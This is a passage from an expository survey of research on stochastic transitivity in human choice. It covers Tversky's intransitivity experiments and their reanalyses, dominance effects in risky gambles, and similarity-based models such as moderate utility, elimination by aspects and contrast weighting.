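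Six of the eight participants had at least one intransitive cycle in their choice frequencies, and the cycles ran in the predicted direction. One participant described choosing almost exactly as Tversky had imagined, by taking the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. When asked, the participant didn't think this method would lead to intransitive choices, but wasn't sure. In general, the participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

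Even the participant with the most orderly choices violated strong transitivity in three of the ten triples, though this person's choice frequencies satisfied the weak and moderate forms in all ten. With 20 choices per pair, chance could account for the three violations.

A second experiment used imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and tailored the applicants' scores to how large a difference in intellectual ability each student seemed to ignore. About 31 percent of the triples in their choices formed cycles, compared with about 20 percent expected from the best-fitting probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity. One student who saw the record said there must have been a mistake, but then agreed that ignoring small differences was a reasonable way to choose.

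### Do these cycles survive reanalysis?

Tversky's statistical test rejected weak transitivity for five of the eight participants in the gambling experiment. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober explain why this count is unreliable. Weak transitivity is a set of inequalities. When someone's choice frequencies violate these inequalities, the closest probabilities that satisfy them lie on the boundary, for example at exactly 1/2, where the standard test is not valid. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne pointed this out in 1985, and their corrected test found a significant violation for only one participant. Few people noticed the correction; Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

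The correction was too cautious. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) applied a more accurate version of the test and rejected weak transitivity for three of the eight. They also computed Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data, and found strong evidence against weak transitivity for six of the eight when the alternative was a model that allows any choice probabilities.

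Regenwetter and colleagues object more fundamentally that someone can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having an intransitive preference. They imagine a professor who meets a student at one of three places: the alumni center, the library or the coffee shop. Given a choice of two, the professor always picks the one closer to that day's classroom. On Mondays the alumni center is closest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni center, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni center, library. Over many weeks, the professor chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. These frequencies form a cycle, although the professor has a consistent ranking every day.

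They therefore tested whether each person's choices could come from some mixture of consistent rankings. For up to five options, this is possible exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality,

P(a,b) + P(b,c) − P(a,c) ≤ 1.

The professor's frequencies just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Suppose a colleague chooses a over b 90 percent of the time, b over c 90 percent of the time, and a over c only 70 percent of the time. These frequencies violate it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is greater than 1. The colleague obeys weak transitivity and the professor does not, so neither condition implies the other.

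By this test, only one of Tversky's eight participants clearly violated transitivity, and another was borderline, with a p-value of 0.05. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students whom they had not preselected. They used an updated version of Tversky's gambles, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as movie rentals and paperbacks. Of the 54 data sets, two violated the triangle inequalities significantly, both from the same student, which is about the number one would expect from false alarms at the 5 percent level.

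This is good evidence that most people's choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings, but weaker evidence that nobody has intransitive preferences. Passing such a test means only that the data did not reject the model, and with 20 choices per pair, quite different models can pass on the same data. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77 percent of violations, but they based this on choice probabilities drawn at random from all those the model excludes. The test may well be less sensitive to the mild cycles that people produce.

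### More recent evidence for intransitive preferences

Ranyard and colleagues compared transitive models directly with models that can predict cycles. They combined Tversky's data with four later experiments on the same kind of gambles, which together had 116 participants. In one of their models, people weigh the difference in probability against the difference in prize. In another, people switch from comparing prizes to comparing probabilities once the difference in probability passes a threshold, as Tversky had proposed.

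For 41 people, or 35 percent of the total, the Bayesian analysis strongly supported a version of these models that breaks weak transitivity. More conventional tests of fit put the number at 34, or 29 percent. Both percentages are hard to interpret. The total includes 26 people whom the original experimenters screened out and never tested, which lowers the rate, but two of the experiments kept only people who seemed likely to be intransitive, which raises it. In the three experiments that tested everyone, the Bayesian count was 31 of 77 people, or 40 percent. In one of those three, by Regenwetter and colleagues, it was 4 of 18.

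For 26 people, the best-supported model violated both weak transitivity and the triangle inequalities, so a mixture of consistent rankings like the professor's doesn't explain their choices well.

The most convincing result is that people's other choices predicted whether they would produce cycles, which would not happen if the cycles were only noise. In four of the experiments, Ranyard and colleagues used an earlier session or a separate set of choices to predict who would violate weak transitivity in the main data. The Bayesian analysis then supported an intransitive model for 20 of the 29 people in the predicted group, but for only 5 of the 31 others with data.

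Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used the time people take to choose to test whether cycles come from noise. People choose more slowly, and make more errors, when two options are close in value, so cycles caused by noise should contain slow choices between options the person valued almost equally. In an existing experiment with gambles and 30 participants, about 90 percent of the cycles that broke weak transitivity consisted entirely of pairs on which the person had been faster than their own median. In another with 60 participants, about 54 percent did.

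Their full method is stricter, accepting that someone prefers x to y only if, within every possible time limit, the person chose x at least as often as y. If someone chooses an option more often only by mistake, they should choose it mostly on slow trials, so it would fail this test. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that when x passes, the person does not prefer y on average, whatever the exact pattern of errors. The proof assumes that errors average zero and that people choose faster when their preference at that moment is stronger.

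Weak transitivity failed in about 21 percent of the possible cycles in the larger experiment and 15 percent in the smaller one. These figures include cycles through four or five gambles, so they aren't directly comparable with the rates for triples. The method could establish every preference in only 21 percent of the cycles in the larger experiment and 54 percent in the smaller one, and of those cycles, 19 percent and 14 percent were intransitive. Excluding cycles with uncertain preferences therefore barely lowered the rate, which should have fallen to nearly zero if noise had caused the violations. The smaller experiment is one of the five that Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed, so the two papers are not fully independent.

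The gambles in both experiments came from studies designed to look for intransitivity, and their spacing matters a great deal. The larger experiment had two sets of gambles, each with probabilities of winning 1/24 apart. The prizes were $1.27 apart in one set and $3.13 to $4.96 apart in the other. All ten of the most common cycles came from the set with closely spaced prizes. In the most common cycle, people twice gave up $1.27 for an extra 1/24 chance of winning, but took the extra $2.54 when they compared the first gamble with the last. Tversky had looked for the opposite pattern, in which people choose the larger prize when the gambles are close together and the higher probability when they are far apart.

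Tversky had also found that the spacing between gambles affects how often cycles appear. He gave 36 other students his original gambles and two variations. With the original set, 13 students showed signs of a cycle. That number fell to 6 when he doubled the steps in probability, and to 8 when he kept the original probabilities and shrank the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10.

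## What happens when one option is better than another in every respect?

Savage's two bicycles are more similar to each other than either is to the pony, and the one with the bell is also at least as good as the other in every respect. Either fact could make the choice between the bicycles easy. In the large gamble study by Mellers and colleagues, no gamble dominated another, so dominance can't explain the violations there. Other experiments included dominated gambles. When people can see that one gamble dominates another, they choose the dominant one nearly every time, far more often than its choice rates against other gambles would suggest.

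### Dominance and similarity

Two options can be similar without either dominating the other. In the pair of long shots that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, with prizes of $17.50 and $9.70, the bigger prize has the smaller chance of winning. An option can also dominate one that is very different from it, as a 90 percent chance of $50 dominates a 10 percent chance of $5.

Dominance makes a choice easy because it removes the need to weigh one respect against another. Suppose, as a simplification, that someone scores a gamble by multiplying the chance of winning by one weight and the prize by another, and adding the results. The difference between two gambles is then

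w₁ × (difference in chance) + w₂ × (difference in prize).

In a trade-off pair, one of these differences is positive and the other negative, so the better gamble depends on the weights, even when the gambles are so similar that both differences are tiny. Someone whose weights drift from day to day will sometimes switch between the gambles. If one gamble dominates the other, neither difference is negative, and the total favours the same gamble for any positive weights. People can therefore choose without knowing how much money a percentage point of probability is worth to them, and two people who disagree about it will still make the same choice.

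### Better and worse versions of a gamble

In *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) tested 22 male students at Caltech and excluded one whose choices were erratic. Each student first made 160 choices between a low-risk gamble with a 70 percent chance of winning about $20 and a high-risk gamble with a 30 percent chance of winning between $30 and $80. From these choices, the researchers estimated the high-risk prize that would make the two gambles equally attractive to that student.

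Soltani and colleagues then showed students slightly varied versions of the two matched gambles together with a third. After eight seconds one of the three disappeared, and the student had two seconds to choose between the other two. One randomly selected choice counted for real money. In two thirds of the trials the third gamble disappeared, because the experiment tested how its presence affects the choice between the matched gambles. In the rest, one of the matched gambles disappeared. The researchers included these trials only to keep students from guessing which gamble would disappear, and left them out of their analysis. Only these trials, however, measured how often students chose the third gamble over each of the others.

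He and Natenzon report the results for two types of third gamble. One type dominated the low-risk gamble, as an 80 percent chance of $24 would. Students chose it 95 percent of the time over the low-risk gamble but only 78 percent of the time over the high-risk one. The low-risk gamble dominated the other type, which students chose 4 percent of the time over the low-risk gamble and 33 percent of the time over the high-risk one. If the matched gambles split evenly, both sets of figures violate strong transitivity:

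| a, b and c | P(a,b) | P(b,c) | Strong version requires P(a,c) of at least | Observed P(a,c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| better version, low-risk, high-risk | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| high-risk, low-risk, worse version | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

Moderate transitivity requires only 0.50 in each row, so it holds.

The even split is only approximate, since most students favoured one of the matched gambles. If they favoured the high-risk gamble, the order would become better version, high-risk, low-risk. The 95 percent would then be where the rule requires it, so the first row would no longer be a violation, but the second still would be. If they favoured the low-risk gamble, the first row would still be a violation. So strong transitivity fails whichever gamble they favoured, as long as they favoured the same one in both cases.

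The students' preference between the low-risk and high-risk gambles may have changed with what else was on the screen. Soltani and colleagues found that students chose the low-risk gamble less often after seeing a gamble that dominated it, and more often after seeing one that it dominated. Shifts in these directions could remove both violations, but the measured shifts were small. On a scaled measure of the change in choice probability, the low-risk gamble lost 0.09 in the first case and gained 0.05 in the second. Bradley–Terry would need much larger shifts. To fit the 95 and 78 percent, students would have to choose the high-risk gamble over the low-risk one 84 percent of the time with the better version in view. To fit the 96 and 67 percent, they would have to choose the low-risk gamble 92 percent of the time with the worse version in view. Any such shift would also mean that the gambles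 don't have fixed scores, which Bradley–Terry assumes they do.

This makes the experiment a less clean test of the strong rule than the rectangle experiment, where people saw only two options at a time, but it is still good evidence against Bradley–Terry.

### What is a small bonus worth?

Tversky's version of the bicycle example, with trips to Paris and Rome, shows how large the error can be. Suppose a small cash bonus raises someone's probability of choosing Paris over Rome from 50 to 51 percent. In a logistic model, the bonus is then worth

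ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04

on the scale of scores. Paris with the bonus also scores 0.04 more than Paris without it, so the model predicts that this person would take the bonus only 51 percent of the time. In reality almost everybody would take it almost every time.

In a Bradley–Terry model, a 95 percent probability of being chosen requires a score gap of 2.94. If each bonus adds 0.04 to the score, the Paris trip would need about 74 bonuses to be chosen over the original that often, whereas people choose it that often with just one.

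As with the bicycles, the problem doesn't depend on an even split. If the bonus raised the Paris trip from 30 to 31 percent against Rome, it would add 0.047 to the trip's score, and the logistic model would predict that people choose the Paris trip with the bonus over the one without it 51.2 percent of the time.

Reducing the model's noise would not solve the problem, because making it 74 times more precise would stretch every gap in score by the same factor. The model would then predict that someone who chose one of two other cities 60 percent of the time would choose it practically always. To fit both kinds of choice, the model would need a lot of noise when comparing Paris with Rome and very little when comparing two Paris options.

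### Constant noise and dominated gambles

Economists who study gambles ran into this problem when they added noise to theories of risky choice. In the approach they call the Fechner model, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, a person attaches a value V to each gamble but perceives it with some random error. The version they most often use is

P(a,b) = H(λ(V(a) − V(b))),

where H is a rising curve, usually normal or logistic, and λ measures how precisely people compare values. With the logistic curve and λV as the score, this is the Bradley–Terry model. As Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, points out, these models imply strong transitivity only because λ is the same for every pair.

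Since people often switch between gambles that are close in value, λ can't be very large. But then the model predicts that they will often choose dominated gambles too. Suppose someone values gambles at their average payoff, and chooses the better of two trade-off gambles 70 percent of the time when their values differ by a dollar. A 50 percent chance of $20.50 is worth 25 cents more than a 50 percent chance of $20. The logistic formula predicts that this person would choose the $20 gamble 45 percent of the time, although it has no advantage.

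In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) compared three accounts of noise using an experiment where participants answered each problem twice. The constant-noise model, which they associate with John Hey and Chris Orme, predicted more choices of dominated gambles than participants made. A model by David Harless and Colin Camerer, in which people make mistakes at the same rate on every problem, generally did poorly. In the third account, the random preference model, people have different preferences on different occasions but apply them without error. Someone whose taste for risk varies still prefers more money to less on every occasion, so this model rules out choosing a dominated gamble and couldn't explain the few such choices that participants made.

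Despite this evidence, the constant-noise model is still popular in applied work, as Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) note in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*. They suggest that this may be because it is easy to estimate.

Dominated gambles are a useful test partly because ordinary predictions separate these models poorly. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, Wilcox simulated people who followed a known model, estimated the model from 100 choices by each person, and used it to predict their choices between new gambles. The estimates explained barely a tenth of the differences between people in how often they chose the safer gamble, whereas the true probabilities would have explained 60 or 70 percent. Even a correct model can therefore predict badly when it has to be estimated. It is much harder to blame estimation error when a model predicts a nearly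 even split and almost everybody chooses the same option.

### Noise that depends on the pair

Giving each option its own amount of noise, independent of the noise in the others, can't produce the pattern with the bicycles and ponies. If people nearly always take the bell and nearly always take the ribbon, but neither improvement has much effect on the choice between a bicycle and a pony, then that choice must be noisier than both the choice between two bicycles and the choice between two ponies. Suppose the error in judging a bicycle has variance s², the error in judging a pony has variance t², and a bell or a ribbon changes neither. The variance of the noise is then 2s² in a choice between two bicycles, 2t² between two ponies, and s² + t² between a bicycle and a pony. The last figure is the average of the other two, so it can't be larger than both.

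Butler and colleagues tested the same assumption without using dominance, in an experiment with 138 students. Each student compared a fairly safe gamble (a 90 or 65 percent chance of £10) and a riskier one (a 25 percent chance of £40) with the same series of alternatives. As the alternative improves, people choose the original gamble less often, and this decline is more gradual when there is more noise. The safer gamble appeared less noisy than the riskier one when the alternatives were sure sums of £4 to £10, but noisier when they were 10 to 25 percent chances of £60. If each gamble carried its own independent noise, the order would have been the same in both series. The amount of noise therefore seems to depend on which two options are being compared.

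Wilcox's "contextual utility" model makes noise depend on the pair by dividing the difference in value by the range in utility between the best and worst outcomes that either gamble could produce. Wilcox wanted people with more risk-averse utility functions to be more likely to choose the safer gamble, which constant noise doesn't guarantee. Contextual utility explained and predicted the choices in a well-known data set of Hey and Orme's better than constant noise or random preferences did. But it doesn't solve the problem with dominance. If all the gambles in a set share the same best and worst outcomes, the range is the same for every pair, so the noise is constant again. Butler and colleagues also found that contextual utility couldn't reproduce their results, whereas a model by Pavlo Blavatskyy could.

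In Blavatskyy's 2011 model, nobody ever chooses a dominated gamble. Each pair of options has a floor, which is the best gamble that is no better than either option in any respect. The chance of choosing an option depends on how far each option's value rises above the floor's value. In the simplest version, value is the average payoff, and the choice probabilities are proportional to those two distances.

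A 70 percent chance of $20 and a 28 percent chance of $50 are both worth $14 on average. Their common floor is a 28 percent chance of $20, worth $5.60. Each gamble is worth $8.40 more than this floor, so the model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. If the first gamble's chance of winning rises to 72 percent, it is worth $14.40, which is $8.80 above the same floor. The model then predicts that people will choose it over the $50 gamble with probability 8.8/(8.8 + 8.4), or 51 percent. When people compare the improved gamble with the original, the floor is the original itself. Only the improved gamble is above this floor, by 40 cents, so the model predicts that people will choose it every time. A model that gives each option a single score can't produce all three of these probabilities.

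That 100 percent is slightly too high for the Caltech students, who chose the dominated gamble 4 or 5 percent of the time. They had only two seconds to respond, so they may just have made mistakes, and it would be easy to add a small chance of mistakes to the model. But that wouldn't explain why most people choose the dominated gamble in some experiments.

### When people miss the dominance

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a recipe for gambles of this kind. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, explain it with a gamble that pays $96 with probability 0.90 and $12 with probability 0.10. To improve it, split the $12 outcome in two and raise one half to $14. To make it worse, split off a small part of the $96 outcome and lower it to $90. The results are:

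- Better gamble: $96 with probability 0.90, $14 with probability 0.05, $12 with probability 0.05.
- Worse gamble: $96 with probability 0.85, $90 with probability 0.05, $12 with probability 0.10.

The better gamble dominates the worse one because it gives at least as high a chance of winning any given amount or more. But the worse gamble lists two large prizes and one small one, while the better gamble lists one large and two small. In Birnbaum's theory, people give extra weight to outcomes listed separately, so splitting a high prize makes a gamble look better and splitting a low prize makes it look worse.

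In *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998) used four pairs of gambles in which one gamble dominated the other, and about 70 percent of the undergraduates chose the dominated gamble. In later work, Birnbaum found rates of about 60 percent among college graduates and 50 percent among people with doctorates.

In the 2016 experiment, 100 participants chose between gambles on a computer, knowing that a few of them would play one of their choices for real money. At first they chose the dominated gamble 64 percent of the time. Birnbaum and colleagues also presented the same choice with both gambles split into the same four probabilities:

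- Better gamble: $96 (0.85), $96 (0.05), $14 (0.05), $12 (0.05).
- Worse gamble: $96 (0.85), $90 (0.05), $12 (0.05), $12 (0.05).

Now anyone can compare the gambles item by item, and in the first round only about 5 percent of choices went to the dominated one. The prizes and their probabilities had not changed, so no score that depends only on them can account for both results.

Participants made these choices too consistently for most of them to be slips. They saw two variants of each problem in every round, and in the first round 46 of the 100 chose the dominated gamble both times, while only 19 avoided it both times. Many made the mistake even when the difference in value was large. In one pair the better gamble was worth about $16 more on average, and 39 percent of participants still chose the worse one in the first round. With practice, the rate of dominated choices in the original pair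 fell to about 47 percent by the last round.

Daniel Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979 that people look for dominance and respect it whenever it is apparent, but they didn't specify what makes it apparent. Birnbaum and colleagues tested whether people who notice dominance only in easy pairs end up with intransitive preferences. Such a person might prefer the better gamble to the original and the original to the worse gamble, yet prefer the worse gamble to the better one. After allowing for errors, they estimated that 8 percent of participants had this pattern in the first round, which was not significantly more than zero, and that none had it in the last.

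However, the choice frequencies did violate strong transitivity. In the last round, participants chose the better gamble over the original 79 percent of the time and the original over the worse gamble about 59 percent of the time. Strong transitivity requires them to choose the better gamble over the worse one at least 79 percent of the time, but they did so only about 54 percent of the time. (This is also slightly below the 59 percent that moderate transitivity requires, but with 100 participants such a small gap could be chance.) The first gamble dominates the second in all three pairs, and participants chose the dominant gamble least often when comparing the better and worse gambles, even though that pair has the largest gap in average payoff. The better gamble and the original both offer a 90 percent chance of $96, so participants only need to compare the small prizes. The better and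 worse gambles have different probabilities for both their large and their small prizes, so the dominance is harder to see.

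## Why would similarity make choices more consistent?

In the experiments so far, people chose most consistently when two options were alike, or when they could see that one was better in every respect, even if little was at stake. A model with a single score per option can't capture this, but one that also has a distance for each pair can. In 1976 the psychologist Henry Halff proposed such a model, now known as the moderate utility model. It doesn't explain where the distance comes from. Psychologists and economists have offered several explanations, some of which allow violations of stochastic transitivity that Halff's model rules out.

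### Value divided by distance

In the moderate utility model,

P(a,b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a,b)),

where u is an option's value, d is the distance between the two options, and F is a rising curve with F(x) + F(−x) = 1. The distance works like distance on a map. It is the same in both directions, it is zero only between an option and itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality. For a given gap in value, a smaller distance makes the choice more lopsided. If all the distances are equal, the model reduces to score differences, and to Bradley–Terry if F is logistic.

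The triangle inequality is what gives the model moderate transitivity. Suppose that P(a,b) and P(b,c) are both at least 1/2, and let r be the smaller of the two ratios of value to distance. Neither ratio is negative, so r is at least zero, and

u(a) − u(b) ≥ r × d(a,b)
u(b) − u(c) ≥ r × d(b,c).

Adding these gives

u(a) − u(c) ≥ r × (d(a,b) + d(b,c)) ≥ r × d(a,c).

The last step uses the triangle inequality. Dividing by d(a,c) shows that the ratio for a and c is at least r, so P(a,c) is at least the smaller of P(a,b) and P(b,c). Strong transitivity requires P(a,c) to be at least the larger of the two, which the model does not guarantee because a and c may be much further apart than a and b.

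Halff proved this direction. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon proved the converse, that any moderately transitive choice probabilities for a finite set of options fit the formula for some values, distances and curve. (They use a slightly stricter version of the rule, which differs only in how it treats exact ties.) To prove it, they number the options by rank and use the ranks as values. They start with distances proportional to the gaps in rank, which makes all the ratios equal, and then stretch the distances of pairs where the choice is less lopsided. Moderate transitivity ensures that this never makes the distance from a to c longer than the route through b. Unless all three pairs are equally lopsided, they stretch at least one leg of that route more than the direct distance, and the stretches grow fast enough from one level to the next that this leg keeps the route at least as long.

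Without the triangle inequality, the formula fits any choice probabilities that obey weak transitivity. Suppose a beats b 95 percent of the time and b beats c equally often, but a beats c only 51 percent of the time. With a normal curve and a gap in value of 1 between neighbours, the distances from a to b and from b to c are each about 0.6. The distance from a to c is about 80, but the triangle inequality would allow at most about 1.2.

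### What choices reveal about distance

In the rectangle experiment, people were right 85 percent of the time when the shapes were similar and 67 percent when they were different. On a normal curve, these percentages correspond to ratios of area gap to distance of 1.04 and 0.44. The gap in area was the same in both pairs, so the pair with different shapes must have been about 2.4 times as far apart. A logistic curve gives almost the same answer.

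When two options have equal value, the model predicts an even split at any distance. We therefore can't infer the distance between the two equal rectangles, b and c, from their even split alone. The triangle inequality only limits this distance to between 1.4 and 3.4 times the distance from a to b.

Here the true gaps in area are known, but with preferences the true gaps in value aren't, and choices alone don't fully determine them. In the earlier example, a beats b 60 percent of the time, b beats c 80 percent and a beats c 70 percent. Even if F is known to be the normal curve, the gap in value between a and b could be anything from about 0.35 to 1.5 times the gap between b and c, so these choices don't show which gap is larger.

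Choice probabilities determine the ranking of the options and also reveal something about the distances between them. He and Natenzon show that if P(a,b) > P(a,c) > P(b,c) ≥ 1/2, then a must be closer to b than to c. The gap in value from a to c is at least as large as the gap from a to b, so the choice between a and c can be less lopsided only if those two options are farther apart. Each clear violation of strong transitivity therefore shows which of two pairs is closer together.

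One can check the distances implied by the choices against the options' measured properties. For the Caltech gambles and the frog calls, He and Natenzon found that these distances have the same order as the distances on a graph of those properties, whether measured in a straight line or by adding up the differences on each axis. This is only a handful of comparisons, but without such agreement, "distance" could just be a name for whatever the scores fail to explain.

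### Shared noise cancels

The oldest explanation is that people misjudge similar options in similar ways. Thurstone's model assumes that people perceive each option's value with a normally distributed error and choose the option that seems better at that moment. In its general form, the errors can be correlated. The choice then depends on the average gap in value divided by the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. The variance of that difference is

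variance of a's error + variance of b's error − 2 × their covariance.

If a child feels like cycling today, both bicycles look better than usual. This makes the child more likely to choose a bicycle over a pony, but doesn't affect the choice between the two bicycles. The previous section showed that independent errors can't make the choice between a bicycle and a pony noisier than both the choice between two bicycles and the choice between two ponies. Correlated errors can, because the error that two bicycles or two ponies share cancels when they are compared with each other.

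The same applies to the rectangles: if tall rectangles look larger than they are, two tall ones will look larger by about the same amount. If all the errors have the same variance and the errors for the two different shapes are uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.82 between the errors for the similar shapes would produce the 2.4 to 1 ratio of distances.

Standard deviations of differences obey the triangle inequality, so this is a moderate utility model, and moderate transitivity always holds. Economists often use a simpler relative, the nested logit model, which sorts options into groups. The distance is 1 between options from different groups and some smaller number within a group. In the earlier example, adding a bonus to the Paris trip raises its share against Rome from 50 to 51 percent, but people choose Paris with the bonus over Paris without it 95 percent of the time. To fit both results,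 the distance between the two Paris trips has to be about 1/74.

The drawback is that the researcher has to supply the groups or the correlations. Rieskamp and colleagues call such models rather ad hoc and say they explain little about why similarity matters. If the researcher can't say in advance which options belong together, the model can only describe choices that have already been made.

### Shared features drop out

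Amos Tversky's 1972 theory, elimination by aspects, describes a process. Each option is a bundle of features, or aspects, with different weights. A person's attention falls on one aspect at random, with heavier aspects more likely to come up, and the person eliminates every option that lacks it. With two options, an aspect that both share eliminates neither, so the person moves on until attention falls on something that only one of them has. Therefore

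P(a,b) = weight of a's unique aspects / (weight of a's unique aspects + weight of b's unique aspects).

Suppose that everything Paris offers and Rome doesn't has a total weight of 100, that everything Rome offers and Paris doesn't also has a weight of 100, and that the cash bonus has a weight of 4. The predictions are:

- Paris over Rome: 100/(100 + 100) = 50 percent.
- Paris with the bonus over Rome: 104/(104 + 100) = 51 percent.
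- Paris with the bonus over Paris: 4/(4 + 0) = 100 percent.

The bonus has the same weight in every comparison. It decides the choice between the two Paris trips because nothing else distinguishes them. Attractions that the cities share, such as museums and good restaurants, don't affect the result, however much people care about them.

The theory also covers similar options when neither dominates the other. If one Paris trip comes with the bonus, which has weight 4, and another comes with a museum pass of weight 2, the theory predicts that people will choose the trip with the bonus 4/(4 + 2) = 67 percent of the time. Neither extra would much change how often people choose Paris over Rome.

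This too is a moderate utility model. The value of an option is the total weight of its aspects, and the distance between two options is the total weight of the aspects they don't share. F is a straight line, F(x) = 1/2 + x/2. With this line instead of a normal curve, the rectangle percentages give a distance ratio of 2.1 instead of 2.4.

Elimination by aspects predicts that nobody chooses an option whose aspects are all included in the other option's. This prediction is slightly too strong for the Caltech students' choices, and it fails badly for Birnbaum's gambles unless the aspects depend on how the experimenter presents the gambles.

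### Small differences lose weight

Another possibility is that similarity changes how much each attribute counts. Mellers and colleagues proposed this in their 1992 contrast-weighting model. The strength of preference for gamble a over gamble b depends on

u(a's prize)^α × s(a's chance)^β − u(b's prize)^α × s(b's chance)^β,

where u is the utility of the prize and s is a subjective version of the probability. The exponents α and β are the weights of money and probability. Unlike in ordinary theories, they depend on the pair. β is small when the two chances of winning are close and larger when they are far apart, and α depends on the prizes in the same way.

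In one fit to the first experiment, the weight of probability was 0.11 for small differences and 0.32 for large ones, and the weight of money was 0.12 for small differences and 0.20 for large ones. These estimates reproduce one of the violations described earlier, which involved a 52 percent chance of $3, a 5 percent chance of $31.50 and a 9 percent chance of $17.50. With the fitted utilities and subjective probabilities, the formula gives 0.056 for the first gamble over the second, 0.076 for the second over the third, and 0.065 for the first over the third. Strong transitivity requires the last number to be at least 0.076.

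The two long shots cause the violation. Their chances of winning are only four percentage points apart, so probability gets the small weight and the larger prize largely determines the choice. If probability had kept its usual weight of 0.32, the preference for the $31.50 gamble over the $17.50 one would have been only 0.009, and strong transitivity would have held.

In the experiments with gains, the fitted model predicted that 31 percent of triples would break strong transitivity, 6 percent moderate transitivity and none weak transitivity. These rates are close to the observed ones, but the model was fitted to the same judgments. Unlike the moderate utility model, this model can break all three rules, depending on the weights.

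Mellers and Biagini published another version in 1994. As Rieskamp and colleagues describe it, money counts for more when the chances of winning are close. In the 1992 version, probability counts for less instead, and the weight of money stays the same. Both versions make money more important relative to probability, so choices between long shots like these don't distinguish them well. Mellers and colleagues suggested testing gambles with exactly the same probability or the same prize, where one gamble dominates the other.

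Other evidence also suggests that people give an attribute less weight when the options are close on it. *Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) discusses the economist Ariel Rubinstein's explanation for a well-known pattern in risky choice. Most people prefer a 90 percent chance of $3,000 to a 45 percent chance of $6,000, but most also prefer a 1 percent chance of $6,000 to a 2 percent chance of $3,000. In both pairs, one gamble has twice the prize and half the chance of the other, so expected utility theory predicts the same preference in each. Rubinstein suggests that 1 and 2 percent seem similar, so people decide by the prize.

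Medin and colleagues also tested judgments of similarity. In their experiment, 58 participants each completed 144 trials, saying which of two shapes was more like a standard shape. The shapes differed from the standard in angle, size and colour. The experimenters arranged the differences so that always going by the largest one would produce a cycle, while always choosing the shape that was closer on more attributes would produce the opposite cycle. If people's choices were transitive, about 72 of each person's answers should have matched the largest-difference rule, and hardly anyone should have fallen outside the range from 54 to 90. Twenty people were above the range and four were below it. So the weight people give a difference can depend on its size even when they are only comparing shapes.

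However, not every model that compares options attribute by attribute fits the gamble data. In Claudia González-Vallejo's 2002 model, people divide the difference in prize by the larger prize and the difference in chance by the larger chance. They then compare the difference between these two proportions with a personal threshold, subject to random error. The model can violate strong transitivity, but when two gambles have the same average payoff, the two proportions are equal. For example, if one gamble has twice the prize and half the chance, both proportions are 1/2. The model therefore predicts the same split between the larger prize and the better chance for all such pairs. In the triple that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, where every gamble has an average payoff of about 87 cents, people chose the larger prize 41, 49 and 72 percent of the time in the three pairs.

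### Variable outcomes blur the difference

Two options can also be hard to compare because what they offer keeps changing. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer with two gambles that paid nothing on average. The low-risk gamble's payoffs had a standard deviation of 5 cents, and the high-risk gamble's had a standard deviation of 50 cents. Participants chose between one of the gambles and a certain gain or loss of one cent:

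| | Chosen over losing 1 cent | Chosen over winning 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamble | 75% | 30% |
| High-risk gamble | 56% | 50% |

The low-risk gamble does better than the high-risk gamble against the certain loss but worse against the certain gain, so no pair of scores for the two gambles fits these choices. The choices also violate strong transitivity, whichever gamble people prefer when they choose between the two. If they prefer the low-risk gamble, they should choose it over the certain gain at least 50 percent of the time, the rate for the high-risk gamble, but they choose it only 30 percent of the time. If they prefer the high-risk gamble, they should choose it over the certain loss at least 75 percent of the time, the rate for the low-risk gamble, but they choose it only 56 percent of the time.

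Busemeyer proposes that people recall some past outcomes of the gamble, average them, and compare the average with the certain amount. If they recall nine outcomes, the average has a standard deviation of 1.7 cents for the low-risk gamble and 17 cents for the high-risk one. A one-cent difference is therefore easy to notice with the low-risk gamble but barely noticeable with the high-risk one. People would then choose the low-risk gamble 73 percent of the time over the certain loss and 27 percent over the certain gain. For the high-risk gamble, the figures would be 52 and 48 percent. These percentages are fairly close to those in the table.

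Rieskamp and colleagues attribute these figures to Busemeyer (1985), *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. But its experiments used other certain amounts, and their results don't match the table, so the figures probably come from elsewhere. The paper's first experiment does provide better evidence for the same pattern. Six students spent 15 hour-long sessions choosing between one of two gambles and a certain −3, 0 or +3 cents, and learned what the gambles paid from feedback after each choice. They too chose the low-risk gamble more often than the other when the alternative was a certain loss, and less often when it was a certain gain.

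This pattern could come from averaging the choices of people who like risk with those of people who avoid it, because the averaged curves can cross even when no individual's do. But Busemeyer found that all six students showed the crossing individually.

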